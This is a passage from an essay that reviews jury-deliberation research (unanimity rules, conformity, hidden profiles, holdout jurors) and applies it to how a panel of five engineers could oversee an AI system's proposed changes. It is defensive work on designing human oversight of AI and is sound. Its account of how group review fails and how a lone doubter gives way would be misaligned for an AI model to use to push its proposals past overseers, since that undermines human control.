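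Jury size had a clearer effect on participation. Observers saw members trying and failing to speak in 13 of the 32 fifteen-person juries, but in only 2 of the 32 twelve-person juries. A group of five should therefore find it easier to hear from everyone, whichever decision rule it uses.

Scottish juries that had to be unanimous were also slightly more likely to have frequent heated exchanges, whereas Hastie's team had found more combative argument under the looser rules. The time limit may explain some of this difference, because Scottish juries that were struggling to agree tended to become more animated as time ran out. Engineers who must all agree before a launch date could face the same pressure.

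Jurors in unanimity juries were more confident that the verdict was right (87% against 76%), but this is weak evidence that their verdicts were more accurate. Of the jurors who agreed with their jury's verdict, 93% were confident in it, compared with 38% of those who disagreed. Nearly half of a jury can disagree with the verdict under simple majority rule, but few or none do under unanimity. If about 89% of jurors in the unanimity groups and 69% in the others agreed with their verdict, that difference alone would explain the whole gap. The greater satisfaction that Devine and colleagues report in other experiments could have the same cause.

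### The tilt toward acquittal

In 1988, Robert MacCoun and Norbert Kerr combined the results of 12 studies that recorded how jurors leaned before deliberating, which made it possible to compare the influence of the two sides. Juries in which two-thirds initially favored acquittal acquitted 94% of the time, while those in which two-thirds favored conviction convicted only 67% of the time. Across the studies, the success rate ranged from 91% to 100% for acquittal majorities and from zero to 100% for conviction majorities.

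Devine and colleagues added later studies. For juries of six, the combined results were:

| Jurors for conviction at the start | Convicted | Acquitted | Hung |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 83% | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 45% | 20% | 35% |
| 3 | 15% | 52% | 33% |
| 2 | 3% | 79% | 17% |
| 1 | 1% | 92% | 7% |

Evenly split juries acquitted about three and a half times as often as they convicted. A likely reason is that a juror who wants to acquit needs to establish only one reasonable doubt, while a juror who wants to convict has to answer every doubt the others raise. Some jurors apply an even stricter standard of proof. In the Scottish study, several jurors told their colleagues that they had to be 100% sure, even though the judge had explained that proof beyond reasonable doubt is less than certainty.

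Overseers would probably lean toward refusal in the same way if their instructions put the burden of proof on the proposal. For example, the company might tell the engineers to refuse unless they are satisfied that the new module is safe. In many meetings, though, somebody presents a plan and asks for objections, so the skeptic has to show that something is wrong. If the AI system's recommendation counts as the normal course of action, an evenly split group may well lean toward approval. A lean toward refusal, like the unanimity rule itself, would help only where the default is safe.

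The tilt toward acquittal may also be weaker outside the laboratory. Devine and colleagues cite two studies of real juries that were evenly split on the first ballot. Five of ten juries convicted in one study, and 71% of 24 did in the other. The samples are small and the cases differed from those in the experiments, but neither study shows a strong preference for acquittal.

When one juror of six initially favored acquittal and the rest favored conviction, the jury still convicted 83% of the time (top row of the table). One member's initial doubt is therefore a poor guide to the final decision, even in a setting that usually favors the doubter. The independent-vote model counts first impressions, so it would overstate how often one doubtful member blocks a proposal. The table can't show how often a lone dissenter gives way under unanimity, because some of these juries could convict without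 being unanimous and may have outvoted the dissenter.

### Longer discussion and better decisions

Most mock juries have had little time to deliberate. Devine and colleagues found that time limits ranged from one minute to no limit, with 30 minutes typical. If time runs out while a jury is still moving toward agreement, the experimenter may record a deadlock that more time would have resolved. Hung juries are much more common in laboratory studies than in real trials, so these experiments probably exaggerate how often a unanimity rule would leave a group stuck. Outside the laboratory, a group of engineers could adjourn, run another test and meet again.

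Many of the participants were students, and before 1985 most read a written summary instead of watching a trial. Their verdicts also had no real consequences. The engineers would have more reason to take care, which should improve their discussion under any rule. Diamond and colleagues raised the possibility that jurors in real cases might debate thoroughly even when they don't need unanimity, and tested it by recording real civil juries in Arizona. Mock jurors may also find it easier to dissent than people who work together, because they need never see one another again.

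More fundamentally, the cases usually have no known right answer. Hastie's team could compare verdicts only with the opinions of legal experts. Researchers studying jury size have sometimes counted a verdict as correct if most people in the wider population would have chosen it. Neither measure shows whether a jury discovered the truth, so the evidence that unanimous juries discuss a case more thoroughly doesn't show that they decide it better.

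Gail Goodman and colleagues avoided this problem in a 1998 study of evidence, which Devine and colleagues describe. An actor playing the defendant made a video in which a child put stickers either on clothing or on bare skin, such as the hands and toes. The child then testified about it at a simulated trial in a real courtroom. The defendant counted as guilty if the stickers had gone on bare skin, so the researchers knew which defendants were guilty. Mock juries convicted 33% of the guilty defendants and 9% of the innocent ones.

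Researchers could test decision rules for overseers in much the same way. They could plant known flaws in some of an AI system's proposals, give the same proposals to many groups of engineers, and randomly assign each group a rule. They could then count how many flawed proposals each rule let through and how many good ones it blocked.

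## Experiments on confident, dominant and dissenting members

Mock juries that must be unanimous talk longer and hear more from their small factions, but this does not show whose view prevails. To find out, experimenters have given one group member an unusual opinion, or made one member different from the rest, and watched how the others responded.

### One extreme member and a sum of money

One member's influence is easiest to measure when the group has to choose a number. Suppose five jurors in a civil case want to award $10,000, $12,000, $14,000, $16,000 and $60,000, and each prefers figures closer to her own. Under majority rule, $14,000 beats any other figure in a head-to-head vote, and the fifth juror would gain nothing by asking for $100,000. But if everyone has to agree and the jurors settle on the average, the award is $22,400, and asking for $100,000 would raise it to $30,400. The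 gap between the award and the middle juror's figure then measures the extreme juror's influence.

*Effects of group decision rules on decisions involving continuous alternatives* (Ohtsubo, Miller and colleagues, 2004) compared decision rules in mock civil juries that chose a sum of money. Groups under majority rule tended to ignore the minority's preference, while groups that had to be unanimous took it into account, if members knew what the others wanted. A unanimity rule can therefore pull an award toward the most extreme juror's preferred amount, even though it makes a yes-or-no decision more cautious.

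A sliding scale lets people bargain over where to settle. In *Group Decision-Making*, Parkinson and Baddeley found that experimental juries had a significant tendency to compromise, and they warn that this can bias a decision if members give ground because they like to conform or have wrong information. The five engineers' vote on the fraud-screening module, by contrast, has no midpoint, so a lone opponent gets either all of what she wants or none of it and has no reason to exaggerate.

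Allowing amendments, such as a limited trial, would turn a yes-or-no vote into a choice of how much to approve, which would reward whoever started from an extreme position. An AI system that asked to switch every payment at once might get a trial on half of them, while a more modest request would have led to a smaller trial.

Russ tested how the decision rule and the extremity of a dissenter's position interact. She placed an accomplice in each of 24 groups of students, who had half an hour to decide how much to award an injured repairman for pain and suffering. Everyone else had privately favored at least $9,000. The accomplice argued for $7,000 in some groups and $3,000 in others, always with the same memorized arguments, and later raised the figure by $1,000 to seem flexible.

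When the accomplice started at $7,000, the others lowered their awards much more if the group had to be unanimous. When the accomplice started at $3,000, the rule made less difference. This pattern was statistically significant for the awards members favored in private and narrowly missed significance for the ones they announced. Perhaps people who need a colleague's vote make concessions only if they think she might be won over. However, every group in Russ's experiment had an accomplice, so awards might have fallen somewhat even without one.

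Members of the unanimous groups were also less satisfied with the discussion and the decision, probably because the accomplice would not give way. In other experiments, unanimous jurors tended to be more satisfied. People may enjoy reaching unanimity much more than being required to reach it.

### Who speaks and who seems influential

In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012), the unusual member was a lone woman or a lone man. The researchers put 470 people into 94 groups of five and asked each group to choose the fairest way to divide money its members were about to earn. They randomly varied the number of women and whether the decision had to be unanimous, and recorded how long each person spoke. An equal share would be 20% of the talking time.

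| Group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 woman, 4 men | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 women, 3 men | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 women, 2 men | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 women, 1 man | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Requiring unanimity brought a lone woman close to an equal share and raised a lone man's share from slightly less than equal to far more. The researchers detected no difference between lone women and lone men in how much the rule helped them, but lone men started from a higher level. They suggest that women in the minority took the rule to mean they should contribute something, while men in the minority took it to mean they should contribute as much as possible.

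Afterward, each member privately named the most influential person in the group. When women were in the minority, a woman came first (or tied for first) in 13% of groups under majority rule and 25% under unanimity. When women were in the majority, the figures were 73% and 53%. If sex had made no difference, a woman would have come first in roughly 28% of the groups where women were the minority and 70% of those where they were the majority. Unanimity brought women close to that baseline when they were in the minority, but further from it when they were in the majority. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 17 groups, so the difference between 13% and 25% is the difference between two groups and four.

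In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant studied interruptions in the same kind of experiment. Under majority rule with few women, other members interrupted women more often to object than to encourage them, and women treated this way came to seem less influential to themselves and to others. Under unanimity, or when there were many women, interruptions of women were more often encouraging than hostile. Men's experience did not follow this pattern.

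These results support the idea that a group listens to a member whose vote it needs. But the lone woman was in a minority by sex, and she may have agreed with everyone about the money. Karpowitz and colleagues deliberately measured who seemed influential, and did not examine whose preferences won. Perceived and actual influence can differ. In Russ's experiment, male and female accomplices had equal effects on the awards, yet group members credited the men with making them rethink and rated the women as less fair and less perceptive. The speaking-time figures are therefore good evidence that unanimity gives an isolated member more of a voice, but weaker evidence that it gives her more power over the decision.

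### Confidence and good arguments

Psychologists divide group problems into *intellective* tasks, where someone can demonstrate the right answer to the others, and *judgmental* tasks, where nobody can. Solving a math problem is intellective, and deciding how much compensation to award for a broken leg is judgmental. The distinction matters because a member can win over a group by proving her point or merely by seeming sure of it.

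Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek found in 1997 that more confident members had more influence on their group's answer. This helps the group if confident people are usually right. But on Li and Suzuki's logic puzzle, confidence barely predicted who was right.

When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a similar puzzle in 1998, 9% of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups that discussed it. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier (2014) tested whether such results come from good arguments or confident speakers. They gave individuals written arguments against their answers, without indicating how confident the arguer was. Many people with wrong answers switched to the right one, hardly anyone switched to a wrong one, and confident people changed their minds as readily as hesitant ones. In groups, a member who had the right answer nearly always convinced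 the rest, even if someone else was more confident.

The decision rule can matter on intellective tasks too. Mark Stasson and colleagues reported in 1991 that groups under majority rule did marginally better at math problems than groups that had to be unanimous. But when every member started with a wrong answer, the unanimous-rule groups were more likely to find the right one. Needing everyone's agreement may have kept those groups working after a majority would have stopped.

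When nobody can prove who is right, people rely more on how sure their colleagues seem. In 2010, Bahador Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to say which of two briefly shown images contained a fainter or stronger pattern. Pairs who could discuss their answers were more accurate than their better member alone, as long as the two were about equally good at the task. If one was much less accurate, the pair did worse than the better member alone. In a 2015 experiment by Ali Mahmoodi and colleagues, people tended to give their partner's opinion nearly equal weight even when one of them was clearly more accurate, which may explain why unequal pairs did worse.

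Where a person chooses to sit can signal confidence. In 1974, Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler used the injured repairman's case with groups that had to be unanimous. An accomplice argued for $3,000, while the others wanted $14,670 on average. According to Russ, he influenced them when he chose the seat at the head of the table, but the same arguments had no effect when the experimenters assigned him that seat or when he sat at the side. The groups disliked him intensely, and one participant offered to break his leg so that he would understand the injury.

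The engineers' decision includes both kinds of task. An engineer who can demonstrate a bug to her colleagues will probably persuade them under any rule. An engineer who thinks the new module is too complicated to maintain has only her judgment, which her colleagues may weigh according to how firmly she speaks. A unanimity rule matters more to the second engineer because it lets her block the decision without proof.

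### The pressure on a lone doubter

A veto protects the group only if the doubter is willing to use it. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was obvious, but everyone else in the room was an accomplice who gave the same wrong answer. As Russ recounts, almost three-quarters of the participants went along with the group at least once, and a third did so on at least half of the trials in which the accomplices answered wrongly. The participants did not have to agree with anyone, did not know the others, and heard no arguments.

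In a 1955 account of this research, Asch reported that participants erred about a quarter as often when a single ally gave the right answer. An ally helped even if his answer was wrong in a different way, so part of the effect came from somebody else breaking the consensus. If the ally joined the majority midway, participants then gave in about as often as if they had never had an ally.

Subtle flaws are the most likely to leave a doubter without an ally. Suppose each of the five engineers has only a 20% chance of noticing a flaw, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices is 33%, the chance that exactly one does is 41%, and the chance that two or more do is 26%. So in about three-fifths of the cases where anyone notices the flaw, only one engineer does.

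Requiring members to agree may increase the pressure to conform. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, some participants learned that the five most accurate groups would win a prize. They conformed more to their group's wrong answers than people who were not working as a group, even though conforming made them less likely to win. Russ suggests that a unanimity rule may also make members think they are working toward a shared goal.

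Deutsch and Gerard distinguished *informational* influence, in which people treat others' opinions as evidence, from *normative* influence, in which they want to avoid disapproval. If an engineer gives way to avoid disapproval, her vote no longer reflects what she thinks.

In *Pivotal voting*, Davenport and Winet (2022) identify another motive, the wish to avoid a failed decision. Using Louisiana court cases among other evidence, they find that people are more likely to vote for punishment when their vote can tip the group into punishing, and that this effect is distinct from the pressure to conform. Unlike a hung jury, a group of overseers that refuses a proposal hasn't visibly failed to do its job. A company could weaken this motive by recording a split vote as a decision to keep the old module, never as a failure to agree.

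### Minorities that stay consistent

Serge Moscovici thought psychologists had paid too much attention to conformity and too little to how minorities change a majority's mind. In 1969, he and two colleagues showed groups a series of blue slides that varied in brightness. Two accomplices in each group called the slides green. Russ reports that when the accomplices did so every time, the other members said "green" 8.4% of the time, compared with 0.25% for people with no accomplices present. When the accomplices said "green" on only two-thirds of the slides, the other members said it 1.25% of the time.

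The consistent pair also seemed to influence people after the discussion ended. In a later test with colored disks, 37 of the 40 people who had heard the pair judged blue disks to be green more often than the comparison group did. A minority may therefore change what people see or believe even when most of them still side with the majority in public.

People can be consistent while varying their answers. In a 1974 experiment by Nemeth and others, two accomplices called the slides "green" or "green-blue". They had the most influence when their answers changed with the brightness of the slide, and group members then thought them more confident and better organized. They had less influence when they switched at random or said "green" to every slide. A doubting engineer will likewise seem more credible if she drops an objection that a new test has resolved and keeps the rest.

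These effects are much smaller than the majority's influence in Asch's experiments. The minorities in both color experiments also had two members, not one. When Asch reversed his experiment and had one accomplice give wrong answers in front of 16 ordinary participants, the participants laughed at him or ignored him. They took two accomplices much more seriously. A lone holdout's influence over other people's opinions is therefore uncertain.

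### Agreement without the relevant facts

A group can also agree from the start because no member knows enough to object. Suppose all five engineers know the same three advantages of the new module, and each also knows one drawback that the others don't. If every point matters equally, each engineer sees three reasons for the switch and one against, so all five favor it, even though together they know three reasons for it and five against. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, a case in which the best option becomes clear only when members pool what they separately know.

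In 1985, Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among candidates for student body president. When every member had read everything about the candidates, 83% of groups chose the best one. When the experimenters divided the best candidate's strengths among the members, so that each read about only some, at most a quarter of groups chose him. The groups could have discovered all his strengths by talking, but discussion did not correct their first impressions.

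Probability explains part of this. If each engineer has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact all five know has an 83% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7⁵), while a fact only one knows has a 30% chance. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer. In a 2012 analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members had all the information.

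A unanimity rule helps little when everyone already agrees, because the group can vote at once. If somebody disagrees, the rule may help by prolonging the discussion. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2006 that groups of three hardly ever solved a hidden profile when all the members initially preferred the same wrong option. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even when every member initially preferred a wrong option.

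Grim, Singer and colleagues simulated this process on a computer in *How Diversity Helps Jury Decisions*. Each of 12 jurors started with 15 of 100 pieces of evidence, some of which were available only to one of two subgroups. At each step, a randomly chosen juror shared one random piece of her evidence with the others, and every juror favored the side supported by more of the pieces she knew. Juries that continued until all 12 agreed were more accurate than those that stopped at a simple majority or at 80%. The advantage was greatest when the two subgroups were equally represented.

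The simulated jurors never forgot anything, concealed anything or gave in to pressure, and they almost never deadlocked. The model therefore shows what unanimity can achieve by making people share more evidence, but it omits most of what makes unanimity risky among real people. Its jurors were also as likely to mention facts that were unfamiliar to the others as facts the others already knew. In one version, accuracy improved when jurors could not always hear members of the other subgroup.

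### Private judgments and the case against free discussion

One remedy for social pressure is to collect people's opinions before they meet. In the *Delphi method*, members write down their estimates privately, a coordinator circulates an anonymous summary, and members revise their estimates over several rounds. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments on the method in 2001. In five comparisons, Delphi groups were more accurate than groups that met and talked. They were less accurate in one and about equally accurate in two. Most of these experiments concerned forecasts and numerical estimates, so they are only indirect evidence about a vote to approve or refuse.

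Members can also do harm by announcing their private opinions too soon. Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found in 2010 that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed, and solved hidden profiles less often. The engineers should therefore write down both their opinions and their evidence, but exchange the evidence first. An engineer with a doubt might then discover that a colleague shares it before either has to defend it alone.

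In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, Hedden goes further and argues that juries should not have unstructured discussions at all. Discussion makes jurors' errors depend on one another, which removes the main reason for trusting many people over one. It also makes people more confident without necessarily making them more accurate. In a 2002 study of mock juries that Hedden cites, deliberation improved jurors' memory of the trial only slightly, and their confidence rose whether or not they remembered correctly. He would replace unstructured discussion with voting, averaging probability estimates, or a structured exchange such as the Delphi method.

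Hedden considers the unanimity rule one of the main reasons for having juries deliberate, since twelve people would rarely agree without talking. He objects that it is therefore circular to defend the rule by saying that it improves deliberation, as its supporters often do. The mock jury experiments cited for unanimity compared it only with other rules for groups that deliberated, so they cannot show that a deliberating jury does better than a silent one. He suggests that a court that wants to make convictions difficult could instead require 23 votes out of 24.

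He also discusses a procedure that produces unanimity without any conversation. Carl Wagner and Keith Lehrer proposed that each member replace her estimate with a weighted average of everybody's, giving more weight to people she respects:

new estimate for member i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ × (member j's estimate)

The weights wᵢⱼ that each member assigns add up to 1. Under fairly mild conditions, repeating this averaging leads everyone to the same number. Suppose a senior engineer thinks the new module is 90% likely to be safe and the other four members say 30%. If they all give each person equal weight, they agree on 42%. If they all give the senior engineer a weight of 0.6 and everyone else 0.1, they agree on 66%. Deference to the engineer changes the answer even though the evidence is the same and everyone fully agrees in both cases. Hedden doubts that jurors could judge one another's reliability well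 enough to set the weights, and notes that averaging can conflict with the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

His case against discussion is strongest when everyone has seen the same evidence and nobody can prove the answer, and weaker for a hidden profile. If each engineer privately sees three advantages and one drawback, averaging their opinions or counting their votes will favor the switch, because neither brings the five drawbacks together. Silent voting would also have prevented Moshman and Geil's students from explaining the puzzle to one another. A structured exchange of written evidence could preserve some of the benefits of discussion with less pressure.

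The political theorist Schwartzberg argues that the choice of voting rule depends on how much members should influence one another. If jurors are competent and ought to judge independently, it makes little sense to let a minority veto the majority's probably correct answer. If they ought to form their judgments together, a higher threshold can ensure that they have reached a consensus. A company that wants some independent judgment and some joint deliberation could have the engineers vote privately before and after their discussion, and ask anyone who drops an objection to write down the fact or argument that resolved it. If the second vote is unanimous but nobody can say what resolved the earlier doubts, the company has good reason to delay the change.

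## What real juries do

Most evidence about real juries comes from vote records and from what jurors and judges report afterward, although one team filmed juries at work.

### The first vote and the verdict

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago carried out the first large study of American juries, published as *The American Jury* (1966). In questionnaires on 3,576 criminal jury trials, judges gave the jury's verdict and the one they would have reached themselves. Kalven and Zeisel also asked jurors from two city courts how their juries had first voted. The side with a majority on the first vote won in about nine cases in ten. They concluded that deliberation rarely changes the outcome and compared it to the liquid that develops a photograph, which only brings out a picture already on the negative.

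If so, a persuader mostly succeeds or fails before the overseers start to talk. But juries often talk before they vote. Suppose seven of twelve jurors enter the room favoring acquittal. Three of them change their minds during an hour of discussion, and the first vote is eight to four for conviction. If the jury then convicts, Kalven and Zeisel's method counts this as a win for the initial majority, even though most jurors favored acquittal before the discussion.

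*Are Hung Juries A Problem?* (Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues, 2002) surveyed jurors, judges and lawyers in 382 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, D.C. Nearly a quarter of the jurors said they had changed their minds during deliberations. *The Hung Jury*, by Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues, reports that about two jurors in ten remembered a vote right at the start, four in ten said the first vote came early, and four in ten said it came in the middle of deliberations or later.

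The same survey roughly confirmed Kalven and Zeisel's figure. Of 89 juries whose first vote strongly favored conviction, 11 acquitted, and of 71 whose first vote strongly favored acquittal, 3 convicted. In total, the minority reversed 14 of 160 strong majorities, or 9%. Minorities that favored acquittal succeeded more often, as in the mock jury experiments, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

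### Fifty civil juries on film

Between 1998 and 2001, the Arizona Supreme Court let Diamond and colleagues film the deliberations of 50 civil juries. Each jury had eight members and needed six votes for a verdict. Most of the cases concerned road accidents or other injuries. Over 95% of jurors agreed to take part, but the lawyers and litigants agreed in only 22% of the eligible trials.

Thirty-three juries agreed unanimously on every claim, 16 ended with at least one holdout on some claim, and one hung. Jurors generally debated the evidence at length and corrected one another's memories, much as Justice White had predicted in 1972. Some jurors pressed for unanimity even though they didn't need it. On one jury, seven members agreed on a modest award and kept trying to persuade the eighth, who wanted a much larger one. When she gave in, the others applauded. She said an argument about the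 plaintiff's insurance had convinced her, but the law did not allow jurors to consider insurance.

Jurors were aware of the quorum rule, however. On 37 of the 50 juries, someone mentioned before the verdict that they did not all have to agree, and on 12 someone said so in the first ten minutes. These early mentions occurred on 6 of the 16 juries with holdouts and 6 of the 33 unanimous ones. The reminder may have discouraged jurors from resolving their disagreements, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance.

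Some juries used the rule to ignore dissenters. One foreperson asked the bailiff whether a dissenting juror could go home. After learning that the juror had to stay, the foreperson told him, "no offense, but we are going to ignore you." On another jury, a lone dissenter explained why an accident victim deserved a small award while the others signed the verdict against him. When two of them began to sympathize with her view, a third pointed out that they were already signing. The judge would also have awarded the victim damages.

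The best evidence that a quorum can harm a jury's deliberations comes from a dispute about a legal instruction, because the dispute had a right answer. The plaintiff had been hurt on the defendant's property. Most jurors thought the defendant was not liable because he had not believed the site was dangerous. One juror correctly replied that, under the instruction, the defendant's belief didn't matter if the site was in fact dangerous. The jurors stopped discussing what the instruction meant once a vote showed that the majority had enough support. Under a unanimity rule, they might have asked the judge.

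Whether their votes were needed also affected what jurors put on record. Two jurors who had been willing to sign a verdict chose not to when they realized it had enough votes without them. On another jury, the foreperson disagreed with the verdict but signed it as unanimous because six others supported it anyway. Arizona's form encouraged this, since a unanimous verdict needs only the foreperson's signature, while a divided one needs the signature of every juror who agrees. A company that requires extra paperwork from its engineers when a vote is split would give them a similar reason to hide the split.

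Holdouts resembled the other jurors in age, education and occupation, and they spoke about as much. Diamond and colleagues found no case in which a holdout's position depended on a faulty memory of the evidence or a misreading of the law. In 14 of the cases with holdouts, the researchers could compare the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given. The judge agreed with the jury in eight and with the holdouts in six. Judges agreed with about four in five unanimous verdicts.

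After the trials, jurors rated their deliberations on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Holdouts | Majority jurors on divided juries | Jurors on unanimous juries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own influence | 3.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Open-mindedness of the others | 4.4 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| How thoroughly the jury considered everyone's views | 4.9 | 5.8 | 6.2 |

Jurors on the losing side were less satisfied, as expected. But even the majority jurors on divided juries, whose side had won, rated the discussion as less thorough than jurors on unanimous juries did. All three groups found their cases about equally close, so harder cases do not seem to explain the difference.

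Diamond and colleagues conclude that civil juries should have to be unanimous. They argue that the requirement makes jurors engage with dissent, gives verdicts more legitimacy and makes odd verdicts less likely. They also think the burden is small. If 3% of unanimous civil juries hang, a quorum rule halves that figure, and the parties retry a third of hung cases, then dropping unanimity avoids only one retrial for every 200 trials.

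Their recordings show how a majority can treat a dissenter whose vote it does not need. All 50 juries worked under the quorum rule, so the recordings cannot show what the same juries would have done if unanimity had been required. The unanimous juries in the table chose to agree without being required to, and a pleasant discussion may have made that agreement possible. The researchers expect that the majority would still have won most of these cases under a unanimity rule.

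### How often juries hang

Hannaford-Agor and colleagues collected court statistics from 30 large urban counties for 1996 to 1998. On average, 6.2% of felony juries hung, slightly more than the 5.5% in Kalven and Zeisel's sample. The rate ranged from 0.1% in Pierce County, Washington, to 14.8% in Los Angeles. In federal courts, where juries must also be unanimous, the rate for criminal trials stayed between 2% and 3% from 1980 to 1997.

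Among 43 hung juries whose final votes the researchers knew, 18 (42%) had only one or two members in the minority. A rule that accepted ten votes of twelve could therefore cut the rate of hung juries from 6.2% to about 3.6%, if it didn't change how juries deliberated. Kalven and Zeisel had found that 5.6% of juries hung where the law required unanimity, against 3.1% in Oregon and Louisiana, where it did not. Justice Powell cited these figures in 1972 when he voted to uphold non-unanimous verdicts. But the sample included only 64 trials from those two states, so the lower rate represents about two hung juries.

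In the same case, Justice Douglas used Kalven and Zeisel's numbers to argue that allowing non-unanimous verdicts would mainly help the prosecution. Of every 100 hung juries, 56 had three or fewer dissenters. A rule that accepted nine votes would turn 44 of these into convictions and 12 into acquittals.

Lone jurors seem rarely to hold out from beginning to end. Of 29 hung juries that reported their first vote, 24 had begun with an even split or a small majority. Kalven and Zeisel had already suspected that one or two jurors could seldom hold out to the end unless others had agreed with them at first. In *Ten Angry Men?*, Colb (2009) concludes from research on conformity that a jury that starts at eleven to one will probably end at twelve to nothing under a unanimity rule. She argues that the rule does more good when two people dissent, because they are less likely to give way and the other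 ten have to answer them.

Members of hung juries often blamed their colleagues. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 4.6 to the statement that there were very unreasonable people on the jury, compared with 2.6 among members of juries that reached a verdict. They were also more likely to think that one or two people had dominated. But people who have just failed to agree are poor judges of who was unreasonable. The evidence also mattered, since according to Hans and colleagues, no jury hung in the cases that jurors considered least ambiguous.

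These rates are low compared with the share of juries that end with a dissenter when the rules allow it. In Arizona, 32% of the filmed juries did. Diamond and colleagues cite figures of 34% for civil juries in Ohio and 57% in Kentucky, which also accept divided verdicts. Where civil juries have to be unanimous, about 3% or fewer hang. Under unanimity, most jurors who would have dissented under a quorum rule must therefore end up voting with the majority or winning it over.

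### Jurors who would have decided differently alone

Waters and Hans (2008), in *A Jury of One*, examined how many of those votes reflect real agreement. They used the survey of felony trials in four cities, which had asked jurors what their verdict would have been if it had been entirely up to them. Of 3,497 jurors, 351 (one in ten) gave an answer that conflicted with their jury's verdict, or with the majority's view if the jury hung. About three-quarters of these dissenters had gone along with the majority:

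| | Would have acquitted, but the majority favored conviction | Would have convicted, but the majority favored acquittal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of jurors | 167 | 184 |
| Held out until the jury hung | 59 (35%) | 23 (12.5%) |
| Went along with the majority | 108 (65%) | 161 (87.5%) |

Between 38% and 54% of juries had at least one dissenter, depending on how Waters and Hans defined the jury's decision in trials with several charges. The lower figure comes from comparing each juror's answer with the overall outcome. Some dissenters sat on juries that hung, so the share of unanimous verdicts that concealed a dissenter would be somewhat lower than these figures.

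Jurors who doubted a defendant's guilt were nearly three times as likely to hold out as those who doubted his innocence, so the veto gives some protection against wrongful conviction, the more serious error. But about two in three of the jurors who doubted guilt still voted to convict. A lone doubter probably gives in more often than that, because half of the hung juries had three or more dissenters, who could support one another.

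The left column applies to the five engineers, with approval in place of conviction. If they behaved like these jurors, a company that counted on every doubter to use her veto would be wrong most of the time. An engineer may find it easier to refuse than a juror does, because she understands the subject and her refusal settles the matter, but having to work with the other four the next day may make it harder.

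Waters and Hans acknowledge a weakness in the survey question. Some jurors may have reported their views before deliberating, and others may have reported what they would have done if they could have ignored the judge's instructions. A juror who thought a law unfair but convicted because the evidence met its terms was following the rules, not giving in to pressure. Over 40% of the dissenters who went along said they had changed their minds during deliberations, compared with about a quarter of other jurors, so some of these dissenters may have been persuaded.

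Other answers point to pressure or uncertainty. The dissenters who went along found it harder than anyone else to decide on a verdict, were less sure of their first votes, and felt they had somewhat less time to express their views. Both they and the holdouts were more likely than majority jurors to say that one or two people had dominated the discussion. This is some evidence that a forceful member can sway a group that must agree unanimously, though it comes from the people who lost the argument.

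Secret ballots were also more common on juries with dissenters. Among jurors who would have acquitted, those who held out were more likely than those who conformed to have served on a jury that voted secretly. Secrecy may make it easier to hold out, but divided juries may also be more likely to choose a secret ballot.

### Votes that stop at the threshold

Until 2018, Louisiana juries in most felony trials needed only ten of twelve votes for either verdict. This let Davenport and Winet separate jurors' wish to agree with everyone from their wish to reach a decision. In data that a Louisiana newspaper, *The Advocate*, collected on trials from 2011 to 2016, 17% of 1,960 jury decisions on individual charges ended with exactly ten votes to convict and fewer than 1% with nine. Davenport and Winet argue that the votes should have clustered at twelve if jurors had simply wanted to conform, and they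 attribute the cluster at ten to the wish to reach a decision.

A simpler explanation for the gap between nine and ten votes is that juries have to keep talking until ten jurors agree, so few would finish at nine even if every juror voted sincerely. The sample may also exaggerate the gap. The newspaper could find jurors' individual votes for only about half of the decisions that Davenport and Winet considered, and only about 1% of the decisions in the final sample were hung. If courts recorded the votes of deadlocked juries less often, some nine-vote juries may be missing from the data. Davenport and Winet had no reason to suspect such a bias but could not test for it.

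Their experiments are better evidence. In one, 261 people each joined a group of four that had to decide whether to fine a player who had kept 80 cents of a dollar and given away 20. Each participant learned that the other three had voted two to one for the fine. When three votes were enough, the participant's vote could decide the outcome, and 60% voted for the fine. When all four had to agree, the group could not reach a decision however the participant voted, and 40% voted for the fine. Participants saw the same votes under both rules, so the inference that drives strategic voting cannot explain the difference.

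In a similar experiment, the other members had voted two to one against the fine. Participants voted against it about as often when their vote could settle the matter (74%) as when it could not (73%). People seem to feel a pull toward deciding the matter when that means punishing somebody, but not when it means letting him off. Davenport and Winet suggest that people may feel differently about acting and leaving things alone. If so, overseers would feel the pull toward approving a change, which is where a company least wants it.

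A larger experiment used groups of twelve that needed ten, eleven or twelve votes. Again, people whose vote could complete the decision were more likely than the others to vote for the fine (60% against 47%). After seeing the others' votes, they also rated the player as more deserving of punishment (4.2 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale). This difference didn't appear among people who gave their ratings before seeing the votes. The wish to finish could therefore have changed what the last engineer believes, so asking her whether she sincerely agrees may reveal little.

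In a final study, people read about a juror who cast the last vote. They held the juror more responsible for the outcome if the vote blocked a conviction than if it completed one. The gap was 0.3 points on a seven-point scale under majority rule and about 1.8 points under unanimity. A lone engineer who refuses to approve a change can expect to bear the blame for the delay, while five who approve a bad change will share the blame.

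Davenport and Winet recommend hiding each member's vote from the others and making members commit to their votes. Both measures suit a small team well, since an engineer who doesn't know she is the last holdout won't feel pressure to give in.

### Ramos v. Louisiana

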